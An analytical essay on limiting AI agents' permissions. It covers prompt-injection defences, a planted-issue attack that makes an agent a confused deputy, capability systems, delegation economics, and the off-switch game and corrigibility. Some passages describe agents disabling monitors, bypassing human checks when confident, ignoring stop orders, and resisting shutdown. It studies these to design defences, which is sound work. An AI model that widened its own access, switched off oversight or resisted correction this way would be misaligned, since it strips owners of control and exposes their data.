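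On a modified version of AgentDojo, an unprotected agent completed 81.44% of tasks and one with Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.86%. No attack succeeded against the protected agent with any of the four models that Kim and colleagues tried, but they counted an attack as blocked whenever the system alerted the user. A user who approved the alert without reading it would let the attack through, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users might do this for convenience. The system raised about three alerts for every two tasks, and many users of Claude Code had already switched off similar prompts.

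The protected agent also took 63% longer per task and cost 88% more to run. Better models may complete some of the lost tasks, since Kim and colleagues used models from 2024. About three-quarters of the failures they analysed came from the trusted agent misusing references or asking poor questions. A more skilful model should make these mistakes less often, whereas CaMeL's planning model can't foresee everything, however skilful it is.

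### What a vague request leaves open

Hardy's solution works because the customer chooses the output file. By handing over the capability, the customer both authorises the compiler to write and tells it where. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which ones, so the agent has to work out which branches the user meant, and it may hold valid capabilities for the others too. If it deletes the wrong ones, it has overstepped even though there was no attacker and it used no one else's authority.

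A designer could make the user select each resource, as people select a file to attach to an email. This would determine which branches the agent may access, but the user would then be doing most of the work. It also wouldn't determine what the agent should do with those branches, unless each capability were limited to one operation.

Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish harmful prompt injection from a legitimate change of plan by where the new input came from and how far the change goes. Capabilities and provenance tracking help identify where an input came from, but they don't determine how far an agent may change its plan in response.

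Some requests require the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Kim and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to find installation instructions for a program and follow them. Every guide on the web is labeled untrusted, so the label can't distinguish a real guide from a fake one that installs malware. Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user, who may know no more about the guide than the agent does.

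Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue more broadly that separating instructions from data misses attacks that manipulate the context and makes agents worse at behaving appropriately in context. They propose using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a hospital may send a patient's record to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. To apply such a norm, an agent has to recognise its setting, and an attacker can try to mislead it about that.

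### When the agent can change its own boundary

An agent that sets its own permission boundary also has the authority to change what it may do. A stranger can't grant anyone access to the user's private repositories, but if the agent can obtain that access, the stranger can try to make it do so.

Suppose a planted issue says that reproducing a bug requires configuration files from a private repository. The agent finds this plausible and requests read access. The program that issues credentials checks that the agent is entitled to request access to that repository, and grants it. The issuer has made the same mistake as Tymshare's operating system. It checked the authority of the program that asked but ignored where the request originated, so the agent became a confused deputy in setting its own permissions.

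The enforcement point can't correct this afterwards, because everything the agent then reads is within its permissions. The logs would show an authorised grant followed by authorised use. If the access doesn't expire, the agent also starts its next task with permissions that a stranger chose. (An attacker who tricks an agent into giving up access can make a task fail, but doesn't gain any authority by it.)

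Hardy's remedy can apply to the boundary too. Along with the task, the user could give the agent the right to request access to certain repositories and no others. A planted issue that named a different repository would then achieve nothing. How well this protects the user depends on how well they can predict which repositories the task might need. A list that is too short blocks legitimate work, and a list that includes every repository leaves the agent as easy to exploit as before.

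Alternatively, a model that has seen only the user's request could set the boundary before the agent reads anything else. This applies CaMeL's approach to permissions, and it would presumably fail on the tasks CaMeL fails on, where the need for access appears halfway through.

The agent could instead be allowed to request wider permissions during the task, with each request carrying a record of the text that led to it. Whoever decides could then treat a request that came from a stranger's issue as though the stranger had made it. But a language model's output may depend on anything it has read, so it is hard to tell which text led to a request. Prompt Flow Integrity therefore assumes that every piece of text the untrusted agent has seen contributed to its answer. By that standard, once an agent has read one public issue, all its later requests for access count as untrusted, including legitimate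 ones. The record would show that a stranger may have influenced a request, but whoever decides would still have to judge whether the task needs the access.

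## Why is giving up access safer than gaining it?

An agent that gives up access needs much less scrutiny than one that asks for more. If the owner chose the starting permissions well, the agent cannot gain anything by dropping some of them, even if it drops them for a bad reason.

### The subset argument

Let P₀ be the set of permissions an agent starts with, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the sets it holds after each change. If every change is a narrowing, each set is a subset of the one before it:

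Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

An agent that can only give up permissions never gains any outside its starting set, P₀, however many changes it makes. This doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, so it holds even if the agent is hostile or chooses its changes at random. The owner can work out the worst case before the task begins by asking what anyone could do with P₀.

A single widening breaks this guarantee. Suppose a coding assistant makes 99 narrowings and then gives itself write access to a second repository. The worst case now depends on what the agent could have added at that step, and P₀ says nothing about that. A ceiling restores a guarantee of the same form, because everything the agent can hold is a subset of the ceiling. But the owner then has to accept the ceiling as the worst case, and it is usually much larger than P₀. (Progent, a system that enforces policies on agents' tool calls,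 uses the same asymmetry when policies change.)

The argument is also less reassuring when the agent's starting permissions, P₀, are broad. An agent that starts with a token for every repository could still do serious damage, even if it can never gain more access.

The argument also doesn't automatically cover authority. If someone gives a new password to the build server that runs an agent's code, the agent's authority grows while its permissions stay the same. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, raises this problem for groups of agents. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve another agent's access, or to write a file that another agent reads and acts on. Parisel therefore counts the actions of other agents as part of an agent's reach if it could significantly influence them. This is deliberately cautious, since a path of influence doesn't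 show that one agent can command another. But for the subset argument to cover authority, the owner has to keep those other agents' permissions from growing too.

### Programs that restrict themselves

Some operating systems already let ordinary programs give up access permanently. OpenBSD, a Unix-like system, has a function called pledge that lets a program declare what kinds of operation it will need from then on. The manual page, *pledge(2)*, lists about three dozen groups of operations, such as reading files or using the network. The system blocks every group the program leaves out, and usually kills the program if it tries to use one. The program can call pledge again to give up more access, but it cannot get any back.

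A related function, unveil, restricts which files a program can see. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the first call hides the whole file system except one path. Later calls can reveal more paths until the program locks the list, so the subset argument applies only after the lock. The manual strongly recommends locking the list.

When a restricted program starts another program, the new one begins with no unveil restrictions, and with no pledge restrictions unless the first program specified some for it. This gap matters for an agent that runs shell commands, because many of those commands start new programs.

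Capsicum (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010), a framework built for the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program restrict its own access in ways it can't undo. The program enters "capability mode" with a single call, and neither it nor any program it starts can leave that mode. In capability mode, a program can't open an arbitrary file by name. It has to work through the file descriptors it already holds, which are the numbers a Unix program uses to refer to open files and connections. It can also reduce what each descriptor permits, for example from reading and writing to reading only, but it can't reverse the reduction.

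Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a program that captures network traffic and displays it as text. Like an agent reading public issues, tcpdump reads a lot of material written by strangers, and attackers had found many flaws in the code that interprets it. The program starts with its user's access, sets up a filter and opens the capture device. Watson and colleagues added two lines that put it in capability mode just before it reads the first packet. A malicious packet might still take over the program, but could no longer make it open the user's other files.

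Watson and colleagues then listed what access tcpdump still had and found that it could read from the user's terminal, including key presses. They removed that access with a few more lines of code. A trace of the running program showed that it also failed to look up the names of computers on the network. The library code for these lookups didn't open its configuration file until it was first needed, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode and couldn't open the file. They fixed this by having a separate local service do the lookups.

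An agent could likewise narrow its permissions before it reads anything untrusted. But with a new task, it has to guess what it will need without a trial run. Even for tcpdump, which does the same job every time, the first set of permissions was too broad in some ways and too narrow in others.

A program restricted by Capsicum cannot restore its own access, but an unrestricted program can pass it extra capabilities while it runs. The restricted program can therefore regain access only from something that already has it.

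### Credentials that can only get weaker

A program can also pass on part of its access. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential designed for this. A macaroon works for whoever holds it, as a web cookie does, but any holder can add caveats, which are conditions the service checks on every request. The holder doesn't need to contact the service to add a caveat, and nobody who receives the restricted macaroon can remove the caveat.

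The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose a storage service has a secret key K and wants to issue a macaroon that covers all its data, which it keeps in numbered chunks. It computes a first code from K and a random identifier, and each later caveat uses the previous code as its key:

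- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The final recipient gets the identifier, the two caveats and s₂. To remove "read only", the recipient would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the last code with s₂ and then check the request against both caveats.

An agent that adds "read only" to its own macaroon still has s₁, so it also has to give up the stronger macaroon, as with the GitHub token swap. The subset argument covers what a recipient can do but not who the recipient is, so a holder could give the read-only macaroon to a stranger unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or network address.

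Several designs apply the same idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if every delegation only narrows permissions, and an enforcement point verifies each one, no agent in the chain can exceed the original grant. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding system calculates each narrower scope, so the delegating agent doesn't have to calculate it correctly.

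Checking that one scope is a subset of another can be hard. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of access to one customer's case, which is narrower than access to all support records. A program can recognise this only if someone has defined how the two relate. The design also requires that the budgets an agent gives its helpers add up to no more than the agent has left. Otherwise, an agent with $100 left could let ten helpers spend $100 each, and together they could spend $1,000 without any one of them exceeding the agent's limit.

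*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that narrowing authority at every step also rules out the confused-deputy problem, because a deputy can never have more authority than its caller. But some deputies are useful because they can do things their callers can't. Hardy's compiler, for example, had to update a statistics file that its customers couldn't change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as an intuition that a few early designs share, not yet a settled consensus.

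### What happens when programs can add rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied what can happen when programs may add rights as well as remove them. They started from an access matrix like Lampson's and added commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it.

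A right leaks when a command adds it to a matrix cell that didn't already contain it. Many leaks are harmless, since owners are entitled to share their files. To check whether a right could reach the wrong person, an analyst therefore first removes from the matrix everyone they trust not to pass it on. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it after those people are removed.

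If no command can add a right to the access matrix, every starting matrix is safe. But once commands can add rights, no algorithm can correctly decide whether a starting matrix is safe for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head over one cell. At each step it reads the symbol there and, depending on that symbol and its current state, writes a new symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a particular final state.

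Harrison and colleagues represent the machine with these entries:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Tape cell i | A subject sᵢ, with its own row and column |
| Cell i comes just before cell i+1 | sᵢ has the right "own" over sᵢ₊₁ |
| Cell i contains the symbol X | sᵢ has the right "X" over itself |
| The machine is in state q with its head at cell i | sᵢ has the right "q" over itself |
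| Cell i is the last cell used so far | sᵢ has the right "end" over itself |

Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, and the machine is in state q with its head at the second cell. Under one of its rules, when the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, changes to state p and moves left. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives s₂ the right Y over itself, and gives s₁ the right p over itself, so that the matrix describes the machine after its move.

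If the machine moves past the last used cell, another command creates a new subject to represent the next cell. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

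Nobody would design a protection system like this, and Harrison and colleagues caution against reading too much into the result. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. But some obvious restrictions help less than one might hope. If commands can't create anything, safety becomes decidable, but the time needed to decide it probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. If each command can perform only one operation, safety is also decidable, but no command can both create a file and make someone its owner.

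In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about how hard it is to decide whether a right can leak when each command performs a single operation. The other was in the step from asking whether a right can leak anywhere to asking whether it can leak for a particular file, which is often what an owner wants to know. The question about a particular file turned out to be undecidable as well.

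Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* cites a later proof by Harrison and Ruzzo that the question remains undecidable even if nothing can ever be deleted, so the ability to delete rights isn't what makes the problem hard. The answer is trivial when rights can only shrink, but it may be impossible to compute when they can only grow.

An agent's owner therefore has no general-purpose checker that works for every set of rules about gaining access. Parkinson and colleagues propose testing every sequence of requests up to a certain length, which would find any short sequence that leaks a right. With rules as general as those in the 1976 model, a longer sequence might still leak one.

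### Restricting how rights spread

The take-grant model avoids this difficulty by fixing the rules. It represents a system as a graph in which arrows show who has which rights over what. Bishop lists four rules for changing the graph:

- **Take:** if Ann has the "take" right over Bob, she can copy any right Bob has.
- **Grant:** if Ann has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right she has.
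- **Create:** Ann can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** Ann can give up her own rights over something.

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) shows that, under these rules, an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though people can create any number of new things.

The algorithm can be fast because it only has to check whether a suitable path connects two points. Among people who cooperate, the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose Ann has the take right over Bob and wants to give him access to a file. Bob creates an empty container over which he has both take and grant rights. Ann takes the grant right from him and uses it to put her access to the file in the container, and Bob then takes that access out. Anyone connected to Ann through a chain of cooperating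 people can eventually get whatever access she has.

An owner therefore gets a quick answer, but the answer may well be that the right can leak. The model is also coarse, because "take" applies to everything the other person has. An owner can't let Bob pass on read access but not write access. Still, the model can represent a common mistake with agents. An agent that can open the file where its user keeps access tokens effectively has the take right over its user, and a checker would find this by following a single arrow.

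The rules cover only rights, but information can spread without any transfer of rights. Bishop describes separate rules for this, including one called "spy". If Ann can read what Bob writes down, and Bob can read a secret file, Ann may learn the secret without gaining access to the file. An agent that gives up access to private code might later read it in another agent's summary.

### Narrowings that do harm

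An agent can stay inside P₀ and still cause trouble by giving up access too early. Suppose a coding assistant changes a setting in 30 repositories, gives up write access, and then finds that the change has broken the tests. It can't undo its own work. Watson and colleagues' repair of tcpdump suggests leaving the missing ability with a separate service, which here could restore the saved version of a file and do nothing else. Otherwise the agent has to ask for write access again, or keep it until the tests pass, which gives an attacker longer to exploit it.

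The subset argument gives no reason to let an agent remove other people's access automatically, because the agent would be using its authority over others without giving up any of its own. In Harrison and colleagues' example system, a file's owner can delete other people's rights to the file. If an agent with that power removes members from a repository to tidy it up, the matrix contains fewer rights than before, but a colleague may be unable to work and the agent is no more restricted than it was. If it removes its owner's access, the owner may be unable to stop it. The take-grant model's remove rule avoids this problem because it lets a subject remove only its own rights.

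OpenBSD takes a middle course. A program can restrict another program that it starts, but the system refuses to start the second program under those restrictions if it would run with a different user's privileges. The unveil manual also warns against hiding files from arbitrary programs, since programs malfunction badly when their files unexpectedly disappear.

Switching off a log or an alarm can also let an agent do more, even though it looks like a reduction in access. An agent might propose to remove a monitoring program's access to its session, arguing that the program doesn't need it, and the matrix would show this as a removed permission. But if the monitor suspends the agent after ten file deletions, removing it lets the agent delete every file its permissions cover. A log that doesn't block any actions still matters if the owner granted access on the understanding that someone could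 check how the agent used it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* includes obligations, such as a duty to log each action, in the definition of a grant. If P is a set of permissions and O a set of obligations, the grant (P′, O′) is no wider than (P, O) only if P′ ⊆ P and O′ ⊇ O. Dropping a logging duty therefore counts as widening the grant, even though the permissions stay the same. Macaroons can enforce such a duty with a caveat that the agent can't remove and that requires proof from an auditing service for every request.

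Under this definition, the owner still needs to check P₀. An agent can switch off an alarm only if its starting permissions allow it to, so the worst case already includes everything it could do with the alarm off. An owner who assumed the alarm would keep working has underestimated what those permissions allow.

Giving up one permission can also make it possible to gain another. This can't happen in Harrison and colleagues' model, because commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent. Real policies often check for absence. For example, a rule might let an agent publish externally only while it has no access to private code. The agent could read the code, give up access to it and then gain the right to publish. Parkinson and colleagues' ban on such combinations prevents this because it covers the whole session.

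## How much discretion should go to an agent whose aims may differ from its principal's?

The subset argument shows what follows from an agent's starting permissions and ceiling, but not how large the owner should make either of them. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly with managers, regulators and legislatures in mind.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the classical model of delegation to Holmström (1977). A principal delegates decisions to an agent who knows more but has different preferences. The principal can use the agent's knowledge only by giving it discretion, which the agent can use for its own ends. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal commits to a set of allowed decisions and the agent picks the one it prefers. An owner who grants an AI agent permissions does much the same. In this version,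 the principal also can't pay the agent to choose differently, which fits AI agents because they don't work for a salary.

### The cost of a rule, of freedom and of a cap

Suppose the right amount of access for a task is a number θ between 0 (none) and 1 (everything the principal could grant). Every value is equally likely, and only the agent learns θ. If the agent ends up with access a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

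If a task needs a level of access θ, the agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. With b = 0.1, it always wants a tenth of the scale more than the task needs. An agent can have this bias without being hostile. When Claude chose a full administrator role to set up read-only access to billing data, the effect was like that of a large positive b.

If the owner fixes the access in advance, the best choice is the middle of the scale. The expected loss is then the average of (½ − θ)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the owner lets the agent choose, the agent takes θ + b, so the loss is always b². Letting the agent choose is better when b is below about 0.29.

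The owner can also set a cap, c, and let the agent choose anything up to it. When θ is below c − b, the agent takes θ + b, which costs the principal b². When θ is higher, the agent wants more than the cap allows, so it takes c and the principal loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives an expected loss of:

(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. At that cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

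The best cap, 1 − b, is the access the principal would choose if they knew only that the agent wanted at least that much. The agent reaches this cap whenever θ is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the average of those values is 1 − b. Ball and Gao give the same condition for a wider class of preferences and distributions. The condition applies here for b up to ½. At b = ½, the agent always wants at least the cap of ½, so the cap becomes a fixed rule.

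### Requests the principal cannot check

Instead of setting limits in advance, the principal could keep the decision and let the agent say how much access the task needs. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies this kind of communication, which economists call cheap talk when a message costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. Suppose the task needs access θ and the agent wants b more than that. If the principal took every request literally, the agent would ask for θ + b. A principal who knows this discounts the request, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the agent effectively reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in.

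*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case of b = 0.1, where the agent wants an action 0.1 higher than the principal does. The agent can usefully send two messages, say "a little" and "a lot". The principal responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. An agent that sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 0.3 it prefers "a little", and above 0.3 it prefers "a lot". The principal's responses are also the best available, because they are the midpoints of the two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1.

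An interval of length r contributes r³/12 to the expected loss. Here the lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, so the loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031.

With more messages, the agent has to be indifferent at every boundary, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. All the intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, so N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Adding up the losses for the largest possible N gives:

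1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Three messages won't fit when b = 0.1, because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 is 1.2, which is more than 1. Once b reaches ¼, even two won't fit. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) points out that the agent then can't credibly reveal anything, and the principal is back to a fixed rule.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
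| Fixed rule | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Free choice | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Free choice up to 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Unverifiable requests | 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.031 (N = 2) | 0.083 (N = 1) |

A cap beats both a fixed rule and free choice for every bias b between 0 and ½. It makes little difference when the agent nearly shares the principal's aims. At b = 0.1, it cuts the loss from free choice by 13%. At b = 0.3, it cuts that loss by 40%, and free choice is slightly worse than a fixed rule.

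A principal who listens to informative but unverifiable requests does worse than one who lets the agent choose, because the second part of the formula is at least b² whenever N is 2 or more. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that the principal does better by delegating than by communicating unless the conflict of interest is large, and that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

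Later work found ways to improve communication. Blume and colleagues show that if some messages are lost or garbled, the agent's remaining messages can become more informative, although this lowers the loss at b = 0.1 only from 37/1200 to 36/1200. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that, for some degrees of conflict, delegation does worse than having an intermediary with a bias opposite to the agent's filter what the principal hears. A reviewing model biased towards refusing access might play a similar role, but the owner would have to get the strength of that bias about right.

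### When approval becomes a formality

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever a reasonably well-aligned agent proposes, because overruling the agent risks a worse outcome. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority. This often happens when the principal has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

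Their model can be used to estimate the value of the right of approval. Suppose the agent always knows the options, its favourite is worth on average 80% as much to the owner as the owner's own favourite, and the owner understands one proposal in ten well enough to choose independently. The owner then gets the full value a tenth of the time and 80% of it otherwise, for an average of 82%. Handing over the decision entirely would give 80%, so the right of approval adds two percentage points, before subtracting the effort of studying the proposals.

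That comparison leaves out disasters, because in the part of the model that uses verifiable information, each side's favourite option does the other at least some good. If one proposal in a hundred would destroy the company's data, the owner's right to refuse could be worth much more than two points, provided the owner recognised that proposal.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating formal authority is that subordinates investigate more thoroughly if nobody can overrule them. This probably does not apply to an AI model, whose diligence comes from its training and instructions.

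Ball and Gao suggest a different way to encourage investigation, which may transfer better. When learning about the decision takes effort, the best set of options can leave out the choice the agent would make without investigating, along with those close to it. An owner could withdraw a convenient all-purpose role but keep narrower roles and some more powerful ones available. The agent would then have to find out what the task needs instead of settling for the convenient role.

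### What the table assumes

How well the cap of 1 − b works depends on how accurately the owner estimates b. Suppose the owner thinks b is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but b is really 0.3. The expected loss is 0.063, which is worse than the 0.054 under the right cap but still better than free choice or a fixed rule. If the owner makes the reverse mistake and caps an agent with a bias of 0.1 at 0.7, the expected loss is 0.015, which is worse than the 0.010 with no cap at all.

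Owners may also have little idea how often tasks will require extensive access. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each arrangement by the loss it causes at the worst possible value of θ. By this standard, no cap or other fixed set of options does better than both free choice, which has a worst-case loss of b², and fixing the access at ½, which has a worst-case loss of ¼.

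A cap of 1 − b has a worst-case loss of exactly b², the same as with no cap, and the owner gains on average from setting it if θ is roughly uniform. A lower cap would do worse on a task that needs full access.

He and colleagues can reduce the worst-case loss below b² only by choosing the limits at random. Their best rule always offers a low default, never offers the options just above it, and sometimes offers a range of higher options. The gap stops the agent from going slightly above the default when the default would do. At b = 0.3, the rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.090 to about 0.081, which seems a small gain for making an agent's permissions unpredictable. If the owner knows only an upper bound on b, the rule designed for that bound still minimizes the worst-case loss.

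Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, also consider agents whose preferences are unknown. They find that, for broad classes of uncertainty, an unbroken range of options is best when decisions lie on a single scale. Not knowing the agent's preferences can also justify giving it more discretion, contrary to the intuition that an unfamiliar agent should always have less. The two papers don't directly conflict, because the principal in *Robust Delegation* is uncertain about more than the size of a bias known to be upward.

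Real permissions don't lie on a single scale. For example, read access to ten repositories is neither more nor less access than write access to one. The squared loss also penalizes a shortage of access as much as an equal excess. Excess access can cause a leak, and an owner for whom that is worse than the delay a shortage often causes should set the cap below 1 − b.

The most important assumption is that losses are bounded. If the agent's bias, b, is modest, the agent takes only a little more than it should, even with complete freedom. The model doesn't describe an agent that wants to delete the backups, however large a value the owner chooses for b.

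*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI whose aims may be the opposite of its designer's. The designer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment, gaining 1 for each patient treated correctly and losing 1 for each treated wrongly. The designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to need.

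In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. Treating nobody would give a payoff of zero, so consulting the AI makes sense only if the designer gives the best case a weight of more than 60%.

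In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer limits the damage by restricting the share of patients whose treatment the AI can influence. If 25% of the population needs treatment and the designer shows the AI only an attribute that picks out 1%, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to receive the wrong treatment, but it can also help at most 1%. Restricting a coding assistant to one repository out of 50 limits both harm and benefit in the same way.

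A principal can also delegate some kinds of task and withhold others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular types of problem can be rational even if the agent is moderately misaligned, as long as it knows or can do sufficiently more than the principal. Even when the principal and agent share the same values and differ only in their beliefs, delegating everything requires what the paper calls total trust, in which the principal defers completely to the agent's expectations.

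The last row of the table would improve if the principal could check requests. Aghion and Tirole separate hard information, which the other side can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An agent that asks for write access because a build has failed offers both. A program can confirm that the build failed, but may not be able to confirm that the repair requires changing that repository. If the principal could verify θ, they could grant exactly the right access and the loss would be zero.

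### The off-switch game

The economic models take the agent's aims as given and address how tightly to restrict it. Alignment researchers have also asked when an agent would have reason to accept restrictions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing human oversight, such as disabling the switch. For an agent with permissions, it could mean widening its own access instead of asking.

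The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. Let U be the action's value to the human, with being switched off worth 0. The robot's three choices then have these expected values, where E means an average weighted by the robot's beliefs:

- **Act at once:** E[U]
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for a human who never makes mistakes:** E[max(U, 0)]

The third line follows because a perfect judge allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, waiting is never worse than the other choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

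For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting for a perfect judge has an expected value of 6, because the judge allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

Waiting is valuable only because the human's decision carries information about U. If the human were just as likely to switch the agent off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would never beat both acting immediately and switching itself off. An agent that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge, because it already knows what the judge will decide.

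The robot can have a reason to ask before it has learned the human's goal perfectly, which it may never be able to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for the user's real goal would also be best for some other goal, an assistant can't become certain of the real goal by watching the user take one of those actions. An agent that sees a user delete three old branches, all already merged into the main code, can't tell whether the user wants to remove old branches or merged ones. By the logic of the off-switch game, it should ask before deleting an old branch that hasn't been merged.

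### When the judge makes mistakes

Real judges are fallible. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. Suppose the judge approves 97% of good actions but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, a catch rate that researchers have measured in practice. In the example above, waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ −1.1

Asking the judge is better than acting at once, which is worth −2, but worse than doing nothing, so the robot should drop the plan without asking. Asking would be better than doing nothing only if the judge stopped more than about 27% of bad actions.

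With this judge, a more confident robot has a reason to skip the check. Suppose it believes the action is good with probability 0.95. It then values acting at once at 8.5 and waiting at about 8.4, because it expects to lose more from the good actions the judge would occasionally block than it would gain from the few bad actions the judge would catch. The robot prefers to act at once whenever it is more than about 90% sure that the action is good.

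Sometimes it is right to withhold an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

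The game also leaves out the human time that asking takes. If each request takes time worth 2 units of payoff, a robot that is 95% confident in its action has reason not to ask, even if the human's judgment is perfect, because asking raises the expected payoff by only 1. Users who switched off their coding agents' approval prompts presumably made a similar calculation.

Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, conclude that a robot with a perfect model of what people want can always do better than one that follows every order. But they also show that, when the model is imperfect, a robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient, while one whose model lacks relevant features is less obedient than it should be.

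An agent may ignore an order because of a gap in its own values. If it weighs speed and cost but has no notion of confidentiality, a user's order to stop copying files to a shared folder makes the work slower and brings no benefit the agent can recognize. The agent may therefore conclude that the user has made a mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raises the related objection that the off-switch argument assumes the true reward function is among those the agent considers possible. Carey constructs scenarios in which programmers specify the possible reward functions incorrectly, and the agent loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, if an action is good under every reward function the agent considers possible, the agent has no reason to think that a human who stops the action knows better.

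### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Revoking an agent's access during a task is a small intervention of this kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adopts this definition and compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired.

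An agent that values finishing a task has a reason to keep whatever it needs to finish, including its access and its continued operation. It could therefore resist losing them even without an instinct for survival.

A designer can reward the agent for accepting shutdown, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent gets 10 for finishing its task. If it gets 9 for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it gets 11, it has a reason to provoke a shutdown or press the switch itself. If it gets exactly 10, it is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working.

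Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produced at best an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the agent has a positive reason to preserve the switch, but only while it is uncertain in the right way and regards the human as a good enough judge.

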